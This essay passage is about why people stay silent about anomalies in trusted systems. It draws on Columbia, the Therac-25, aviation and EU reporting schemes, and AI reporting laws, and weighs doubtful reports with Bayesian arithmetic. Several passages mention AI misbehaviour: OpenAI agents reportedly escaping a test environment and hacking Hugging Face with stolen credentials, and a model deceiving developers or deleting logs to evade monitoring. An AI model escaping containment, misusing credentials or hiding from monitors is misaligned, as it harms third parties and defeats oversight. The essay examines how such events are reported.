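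Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had calibrated it on pieces of up to three cubic inches, but the foam that hit the shuttle was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. They also trusted the carbon panels, which people had long believed foam could not harm.

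Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, coordinated the agency's engineers on the problem. On Sunday he e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing. According to Spaceflight Now, he never received an answer. On Tuesday 21 January a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team held its first formal meeting and chose Rocha to ask for images. He wrote to his managers that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

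He sent the request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command. The Board concluded that this was partly why shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers would like to have rather than an operational need. A manager at a contractor had made a separate, informal inquiry on behalf of staff on the team.

On Wednesday morning Hale asked the military to start planning for the images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, tried to find out who wanted them by asking several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports Ham's account that she spent the day looking for the source of the request, couldn't find it, and did not learn until weeks after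 the accident which engineers had wanted the images.

Some members of the team heard about the refusal before they met again that afternoon. They did not know that managers were partly responding to Hale's inquiry, and took the refusal as a final answer to their own. A contractor's manager had told the team's other leader that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show how bad the damage was to get images, but they wanted the images to find that out.

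In an interview for *The Insider Who Knew* (Levin, 2008), Rocha later compared this to hearing a car crash outside, when someone asks him whether to call an ambulance but forbids him to look out of the window. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (Rocha, 2011), he calls the prevailing attitude "Prove it's unsafe first!" The Board's account supports him, since managers refused to look at the wing without first asking anyone to prove that it was sound.

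After the meeting, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "the wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and asked whether the engineers could speak to their director before Friday's management meeting. He quoted the NASA posters, "If it's not safe, say so", and added, "Yes, it's that serious."

He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but he didn't send it. He told the Board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command, and that he would defer to management because he had already raised the matter. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. He declined because he thought managers who had already decided were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data. Although he was a senior engineer who thought seven people might die, he was stopped by two beliefs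 that Detert and Edmondson described eight years later, that you shouldn't go over your boss's head and that you need solid data.

On 24 January the team told managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. Rocha writes that the team's presentation cited high uncertainty but did not emphasise it clearly. He kept debating the danger with other engineers and told Levin he had felt "pretty alone. And kind of crazy." On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

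*Chicken Littles and Ostriches at NASA* (2003), a New York Times editorial based on the paper's reporting the day before, says that an unnamed manager told Rocha he refused to be a "Chicken Little", the folk-tale character who thinks the sky is falling, by raising alarms. Rocha retorted that NASA was behaving like "an ostrich with its head in the sand". People often repeat that the manager called Rocha a Chicken Little, but in this account he was talking about himself, so the remark is better evidence of his fears than of his opinion of Rocha. He apparently expected his own superiors to think him hysterical if he passed the request on, so the fear of looking paranoid stopped a report one level above the person who made it.

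Rocha was labeled too. He recalls hearing "You're not a team player", and writes of a "Rocha filter", a perception that he overstated problems. Yet according to the editorial, his fellow engineers chose him as their spokesman because he was known for precision and integrity. A good personal reputation evidently wasn't enough, at least with evidence this weak.

Trust in the shuttle only partly explains the silence. Foam had struck shuttles before without destroying one, and a formal review one mission earlier had accepted the risk. The Board observed that calling foam a threat now would have meant contradicting a consensus that many of the people involved had helped to reach. Ham called the earlier reasoning "lousy" in an e-mail during the flight, but she also believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. *NASA's Procedures, Culture Under Fire* says she may have been right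 about that, and Rocha says that nobody will probably ever know whether NASA could have saved the crew. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked how good the images would be or what they would cost.

An organisation can avoid part of this trap by requiring anyone who asks a reporter for proof to give her the means to obtain it or explain in writing why not. Rocha wonders whether his team should have submitted a formal request known as a "chit", which would have forced an official reply. He also advises engineers to take a warning to their superiors with a group of experts, because a lone messenger is easier to dismiss. NASA encouraged dissent after the accident, but by 2011 he thought managers were inviting it less strongly and "one has to be quite assertive" again.

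### Surveys of people who work on AI

In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, adds that 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

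Headlines reported this as silence about safety, but the question covered more than safety. An engineer who said nothing about an inflated benchmark score would count the same as one who said nothing after watching a model deceive its testers. If half of the silent respondents had only capability or accuracy in mind, the figure for safety would be 41%. The question also asked about silence and its motive together. Someone who said nothing because she assumed she had misread the output would have to answer no, even though a system's good reputation produces exactly this kind of silence.

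"AI worker" could mean a researcher who trains frontier models or a salesperson at a company that uses one. The 82% describes the industry only if the respondents resemble the people who work in it, and a marketing agency benefits from a striking number whether or not they do. It would be a mistake to treat the figure as a measured rate.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that AI companies are unusually bad. More than twenty years earlier, Milliken and colleagues asked a different question of a tiny sample of employees in ordinary industries, and 85% said they had held something back at work. Most people will probably say yes when a survey asks whether they have ever done so.

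Better evidence is scarce. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at some of the leading AI companies. That was more than two years ago, and the finding doesn't show that these workers kept quiet, because people who are worried may still tell their managers regularly.

A developer could estimate how much its staff are holding back by asking whether they saw a model do anything in the past month that they couldn't explain, what it was, and whether they reported it. Those who didn't report it could be asked whether they thought they had made a mistake, couldn't prove anything, assumed someone else had reported it, or feared what people would think. An outside body should collect the answers, since people who won't tell their manager about an anomaly may not admit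 that to their manager. The results would be most useful broken down by system. If staff report four in five of the oddities they see in an experimental model but only one in five of those in the company's flagship, the difference is probably due to the flagship's reputation.

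## Protecting the person who reports

An employee risks less by reporting an anomaly if the people who decide on her career never learn that she reported it, or if her employer has promised not to hold the report against her. But hiding her name makes the report harder to investigate, and a promise of immunity may let off someone who deserved discipline.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, railways, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe a system by seven choices:

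- its purpose, usually either to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and who receives the reports
- whether it collects safety, security or rights incidents
- how close to harm an event must have come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim write that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. An anomaly channel is meant for learning, which is another reason to keep it separate from the misconduct hotline.

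### What happens to a pilot's report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

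The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which does not enforce the rules of the air. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

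1. A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else sends NASA a form, online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to process it. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, with identities removed, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. Analysts bring together reports of the same event in one record.
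4. If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy.
6. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. Reports that they have analysed in full go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

A report is *confidential* if the body that receives it knows who wrote it and hides this from everyone else, and *anonymous* if nobody knows who wrote it. NASA's reports start out confidential, so that an analyst can call the reporter with questions, and become anonymous once NASA has returned the strip. After that, NASA can't identify the reporter. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA who the reporters are, and its 2021 circular states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

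The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

Much of this concerns human error, but the system also receives reports of equipment faults. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA issued from 2014 to 2023, 295 were about aircraft systems, the second most common subject after the state of airports. Some reports describe oddities that people elsewhere might dismiss. In 2023 NASA passed on a report that charts differed in how they showed a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed that its charts showed different directions for the loop and said it expected to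 have them corrected by October.

NASA couldn't have corrected the charts itself because it has no authority over airlines, airports or the FAA, which is part of why people trust it. Nobody has measured how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. The case for the system rests on 50 years of heavy use and on changes it helped bring about, such as the 1981 rule against distracting activities in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

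### The limits of immunity

Confidentiality doesn't protect a pilot whose mistake reaches the FAA by another route, for example because a controller saw it. Immunity covers that situation. The pilot produces the stamped strip, and the FAA may still find that she broke a rule but won't fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
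- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- she sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

The protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with the reporter's name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The system therefore protects pilots most when they report near misses.

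Immunity makes silence riskier than reporting for someone who has broken a rule, because she may get caught anyway and a report protects her from punishment. This probably explains much of the jump in near-collision reports when the FAA granted immunity, and the collapse when it withdrew it. But a mechanic who merely saw an instrument behave strangely has broken no rule, so she benefits from having her name withheld and hardly at all from immunity. An organisation that copied only the immunity might receive many reports from people who had broken rules but few reports of anomalies.

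The case for ordinary discipline is that immunity can protect careless people as well as unlucky ones. The FAA's conditions for immunity handle this fairly well for pilots but would suit an AI developer badly. Suppose an engineer deliberately gives an AI agent wider permissions than the rules allow, to save time, and then sees it do something she can't explain. The FAA's conditions would deny her immunity because she broke the rule on purpose. Yet hers may be the only report of how the agent behaves with those permissions. A developer could promise not to discipline staff on the basis of their own reports unless they meant to cause harm, and accept that a few people will abuse this promise.

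### Why anonymity makes reports hard to investigate

Anonymity gives the reporter the strongest protection, because managers, courts and careless colleagues can't reveal a name they don't have. But Wei and Heim cite evidence that people still fear reprisals in anonymous systems, presumably because they doubt the promise of anonymity or expect someone to guess who they are.

Anonymity makes a report safer to send, but it also prevents investigators from asking the reporter questions. Often only she can show that she didn't cause the odd result herself. An investigator will want to know what she typed just before, which version she was using, and whether she tried again. If nobody can answer, someone will most likely close a report about a trusted system as user error.

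An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between receiving more reports and being able to settle them. Suppose 100 employees each notice an anomaly. If they must report publicly under their own names, 20 do so, and investigators can settle 70% of the reports, or 14. If the channel is anonymous, 40 report, but investigators can settle only 25%, or ten. If the channel is confidential, 30 report, and because investigators can phone them, they again settle 70%, or 21. The confidential channel does best here, but if staff distrusted the people running it so much that only ten used it, investigators would settle seven reports, fewer than with the anonymous channel.

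The report itself can also reveal who wrote it. If only one person was on shift when the system failed, removing her name does little to hide her identity. A saved transcript may also show her account, her project and the way she writes. A small intake team could keep the full transcript, ask her any follow-up questions, and give the engineers a version with those details removed.

### A duty to report

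EU aviation law combines compulsory reporting with protection for the reporter. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers, aircraft designers and several other groups must report certain types of event, including system malfunctions, if the event may represent a significant risk to safety. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their employer then has 72 hours to pass the details to the authorities.

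Every employer must also run a voluntary channel for anything else that a reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard. Neither the compulsory nor the voluntary channel requires harm to have occurred. An engineer who is unsure whether an oddity meets the compulsory threshold can still report it. The employer may put both kinds of report into a single system.

The regulation protects the reporter in several ways:

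- The employer must appoint someone to handle reports independently. Other staff may see names only where an investigation absolutely requires it.
- National databases may not contain anyone's name.
- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter has told them, and nobody may use the reports to attribute blame or liability.
- Subject to national criminal law, governments must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it.
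- Employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks these rules.

Most of this protection against penalties and proceedings does not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a serious disregard for an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The regulation calls this approach *just culture*. It is more generous than the FAA's list in some respects, since it has no ten-day deadline and does not exclude accidents. But it is also vaguer, and a nervous engineer would find it harder to predict whether a tribunal would call her failure profound than to check whether she had met a deadline.

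A duty to report may also reduce the damage to her reputation. When reporting is a choice, her colleagues may infer that she is disloyal or excitable. If the rules require a report, she can say that she had no choice. Under the regulation's preamble, someone who was obliged to report an event, deliberately kept quiet and then appears in a colleague's report should lose her protection and face penalties. That makes silence risky when several people saw the same thing. It has little effect when only one person noticed, because nobody can prove what she saw, and no effect on someone who honestly thinks she misread the screen.

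The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020), a review of the regulation's first years, records a notable rise in reports. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, whereas a statistical projection without it showed no further fall. But the Commission acknowledged that it could not separate the regulation's effect from that of other safety measures. It also found that readers could still work out who had written a report, especially in small organisations, and that 11 member states had failed to appoint the body meant to hear complaints about retaliation. Some governments said that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis.

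Duties on companies work differently, because a company's lawyers can look for gaps in the definition of what must be reported. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to unclear American rules by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety, in one case before recalling cars for the same defect. When state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A legal duty therefore suits events that outsiders can define and check. They can't do either for an event described only as odd, which is why most industries collect near misses through voluntary channels.

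### Reporting inside the organisation or outside it

The people inside a company know the system, can read its logs and can repair it, so a report to them is the quickest way to a fix. But they may also have built, sold or vouched for it. An outside body has less at stake, though Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes have reason to discourage reports that would make them look bad, and that agencies without the power to punish tend to earn more trust.

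Independence alone did not make the model work on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved airlines and unions from the start, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI would be as easy. AI developers compete fiercely, have almost no unions, and already hesitate to share details of their models.

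An outside channel on its own would also miss people who don't think to use it. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. An employee who sees a puzzling output will probably also tell whoever is nearest. It seems better to offer an internal channel as well and let the outside body receive copies of its reports, as NASA does when airlines forward reports from their own systems.

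Companies that share reports with outside organizations have their own fears, chiefly that the reports will become public. On 28 October 2026 the FAA issued an order that generally exempts safety information shared through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership, from freedom-of-information requests. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, notes that the exemption doesn't cover information about crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and that the order doesn't change NASA's system. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on a warning, although the FAA may publish findings with identities removed.

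### What AI laws cover

California's SB 53 comes closest of any American law to requiring AI developers to have an anomaly channel. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

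These large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, the company must send the reporter a monthly update and tell its board every quarter about the reports and its responses. The monthly update is a good rule for any anomaly channel, because it gives the reporter some evidence that someone has read her report.

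The channel is narrow both in whom it covers and in what they can report. The law guarantees it only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors are excluded, though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A covered employee can report a breach of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

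LawAI also points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. If her identity is revealed and her evidence was weak, she may have no claim. The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000, although an employee could also sue for damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of employees' rights.

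SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) adds that members of the public can report incidents. Most types of incident that the law defines as critical require harm to have already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

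Suppose an engineer notices an hour missing from the activity log of a widely trusted model. If she could show that the model had deleted the entries to avoid monitoring, her employer might have to report it. But she only knows that the hour is missing, and a storage fault is a likelier cause. She can't point to a specific danger or a breach of the law, so SB 53 gives her little protection at the stage when a report would be most useful. The aviation schemes would accept an equivalent report.

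| | Who reports to whom | Compulsory? | Who knows the reporter? | Anomalies without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Anyone in aviation to NASA | No | NASA, until it returns the strip | Yes |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation staff to their employer or the authorities | For listed events | The people who handle reports | Yes, if the reporter sees a potential hazard |
| SB 53, staff channel | Covered employees to a large developer | No | Nobody, if the employee so chooses | Only with signs of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law |
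| SB 53, incident reports | Developers and the public to the state | For developers | The state knows which developer reported | Only certain deception by a model |

New York's existing whistleblower law is broader in one respect. LawAI notes that it protects contractors and covers reports of dangers to public health and safety that break no law, including significant harm to a single person. The state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, deals with reports by companies. As amended to bring it closer to SB 53, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

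The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A similar duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has been delaying the start of the rules for those systems. Neither duty covers an anomaly that hasn't yet done harm. The high-risk rules have one feature worth copying. As Wei and Heim note, a company may send an incomplete first report and add its findings later, so it doesn't have to diagnose a fault before reporting it.

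The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and then answer the Office's questions through a secure mailbox. This restores some of the follow-up that anonymity prevents, but only if the reporter logs in again. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. But the tool is for reporting suspected breaches of the law, and the engineer with the missing hour doesn't know of any.

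Users get less attention than staff in most of these laws, but since August 2023 China has required generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems. Elsewhere, Wei and Heim found in 2025 that some developers had no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always capture what had happened.

### What AI developers promise their staff

The laws don't cover early anomalies, so staff depend mainly on their employer's own policies. OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, and its staff can also use an anonymous hotline. In the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which offers a helpline and forbids retaliation.

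These policies mainly cover misconduct and broken commitments. An employee can use them if she thinks a colleague has hidden a test result. They are less useful to someone who has seen a model do something strange but suspects no wrongdoing, because she would have to report it as an accusation. A developer could easily fix this by adding unexplained behaviour to what staff may report and having someone outside the legal department receive those reports.

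Staff also judge a written promise by what they see happen to their colleagues. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information.

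The dispute grew out of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details.

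Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

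An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company that lets investigators in still has secrets to protect, and an employee can breach a reasonable rule while doing valuable safety work. Neither side describes the case as punishment for reporting an anomaly.

The effect on colleagues is also largely unknown. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way people talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. They knew that culture well, but they are parties to the dispute. The number of concerns staff raised before and after October would be better evidence, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

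Employees may still be cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who wants to show METR a puzzling transcript can't learn from the company's statements what the three did wrong, so her safest choice is to share nothing. SB 53 wouldn't reassure her much. Its protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, and certain people inside the company, but not to an independent evaluator. LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either.

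A developer that invites outside investigators could remove much of this uncertainty before they arrive. It could tell staff in writing what they may share and name someone who will answer questions about the rest within a day. If that person approves a disclosure and the company later objects, it should raise the objection with the approver and not involve the employee.

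## Judging a single report about a trusted system

Someone who receives a report about a trusted system will usually suspect that the reporter made a mistake, and will usually be right. But that alone doesn't justify closing the report. Whether to investigate depends on how likely a fault is, how much work it would take to check, and what could happen if nobody does.

### What a doubtful report is worth

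Suppose the receiver puts the chance of a system fault at 1% before she reads the report. That is her prior. The report describes a wrong total. She would expect a report like it half the time if the system were at fault, and one time in ten if it weren't. The report is therefore five times more probable if there is a fault, and this figure of 5 is its *likelihood ratio*. She can combine it with her prior as follows:

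1. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99.
2. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 5 to 99.
3. Odds of 5 to 99 are a probability of 5 in 104, or about 4.8%.

The report raises the probability of a fault nearly fivefold, but she should still be about 95% sure that the system is fine. It would therefore be accurate for her to write "probably user error" on the report.

Now suppose an investigation costs $2,000 and a missed fault costs $1,000,000. Closing the report saves $2,000 but carries a 4.8% chance of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of about $48,000. An investigation pays for itself whenever the chance of a fault is above 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2%, and the chance here is 24 times that.

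| Cost of missing the fault | Chance of a fault above which a $2,000 investigation pays | Investigate at 4.8%? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.2% | Yes |
| $100,000 | 2% | Yes |
| $40,000 | 5% | No, narrowly |
| $10,000 | 20% | No |

Two help desks with the same doubts about a report can therefore both be right when one closes it and the other keeps it open. Closing it is probably correct if the software only books meeting rooms.

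The table assumes that an investigation always finds the fault if there is one. If it finds only one real fault in ten, each threshold rises tenfold. The threshold for the million-dollar fault becomes 2%, so an investigation still pays.

It also assumes that the organisation can afford to act on the answer. Investigating all 500 reports in the earlier example would cost $1 million, which few help desks have. They can spend ten minutes on every report, then pay for full investigations where the chance of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do is greatest. Some reports that deserve an investigation still won't get one, and staff should record the reason as lack of money rather than "user error", which may be false.

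The system's reputation belongs in this calculation once, as the prior. The receiver can easily count it again while reading the report, by reasoning that the system never fails, so the reporter must have misread the screen. Multiplying by the odds of 1 to 99 a second time turns 5 to 99 into 5 to 9,801, a chance of 0.05%, and closing even a report with a million dollars at stake then looks justified. The report can still lose weight for other reasons, such as an obvious typing error in the screenshot.

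The prior may also be wrong, especially if it comes from the help desk's own log, which in the earlier example recorded only one in a hundred of the trusted system's faults. If the true prior were 10%, the same report would mean a 36% chance of a fault, and the receiver would hardly call the report doubtful.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode used a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron mode, with equipment in the beam's path to convert it to X-rays and even out their intensity. In electron mode, magnets spread the weaker beam to a safe concentration. If the equipment didn't match the beam, the patient could receive a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

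Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

AECL in effect wrote down a prior in its 1983 safety analysis, which put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. AECL gave no justification for the number and left out programming errors. For anyone who took that figure at face value, no report from a patient or physicist could raise the probability to a threshold of even 0.2%, because that would require a likelihood ratio of about 200 million.

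The figure did not account for the possibility that the analysis was wrong. Suppose AECL had allowed a 1% chance that it had overlooked an important cause, and a 10% chance that, if so, the machine had caused any given unexplained burn. Its prior would have been 0.1%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 5 would have raised this to 0.5%, enough to justify an investigation.

The first known overdose happened on 3 June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman felt "this red-hot sensation" when the machine came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddening to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as if a burn had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses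 of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

After finding a strange injury, the hospital physicist, Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, which might have caused the injury. Three days later AECL's engineers called back to say that it couldn't. The company later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the incident to it before March 1986, although Still had posed "some rather odd questions". AECL evidently didn't count his call as a report because he had phrased it as a question. Leveson and Turner argue that the call should have led to an extensive investigation.

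On 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds, displayed "H-tilt" and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, and the same thing happened. The machine locked after the fifth pause. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, and staff treated six more patients that day. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

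AECL took this injury seriously enough to send an engineer. It couldn't reproduce the fault, but suspected a switch that sensed the position of the turntable carrying the machine's beam equipment. While looking for the cause, it found and corrected design weaknesses. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of at least 100,000). Yet it told the FDA in its final report that it could "only suspect" the cause of the injury. Leveson and Turner think the real cause was probably software.

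That claim did harm at the next hospital. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red mark on her hip after treatment. Staff considered whether her chemotherapy or the slotted trays that shape the beam had caused it. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires didn't match the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have produced the damage. It also wrote that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it knew about Hamilton and had received notice of the Georgia patient's lawsuit.

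The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that staff had not believed in an overdose because of the new safety devices and AECL's claimed improvement, which he calculated as 10,000,000 percent. They had relied on AECL's figure instead of making their own estimate of how likely an overdose was. They could not test the machine more thoroughly and, as far as they knew, there were no other cases to make them suspicious.

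Operators had learned to trust the machine too. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine also stopped constantly for reasons unrelated to patients' safety. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many of the messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A message that appears dozens of times on days when nobody gets hurt has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it carries almost no information about danger, so operators weren't foolish to ignore it.

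### How a hospital physicist reproduced the fault

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not tell that the patient was getting up from the table to find help. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him again.

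A doctor suspected an electric shock. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day, couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54, and suggested an electrical problem. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says AECL told him it knew of no overexposure accidents. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, so the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing error, and the machine burned the face of another man, who died of his overdose, as did the first patient.

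Hager took the machine out of service and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she typed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, the screen showed the correction but part of the software kept using the old settings. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the malfunction at will.

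The next day an AECL engineer called to say he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster. AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads. The machine had reported an underdose because its sensors could not correctly measure such a concentrated beam.

AECL's failure to reproduce the Tyler fault in March deserved very little weight, because an engineer who typed slowly had almost no chance of triggering it, however many days he spent trying. For the report with a 4.8% chance of a fault, if investigators run tests that would expose a real fault 90% of the time and find nothing, the chance drops to 0.5%. If their tests would expose it only 10% of the time, the chance drops only to 4.3%. Investigators who report that they couldn't reproduce a problem should also estimate how likely they were to succeed, and ask the reporter to show them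 what she did.

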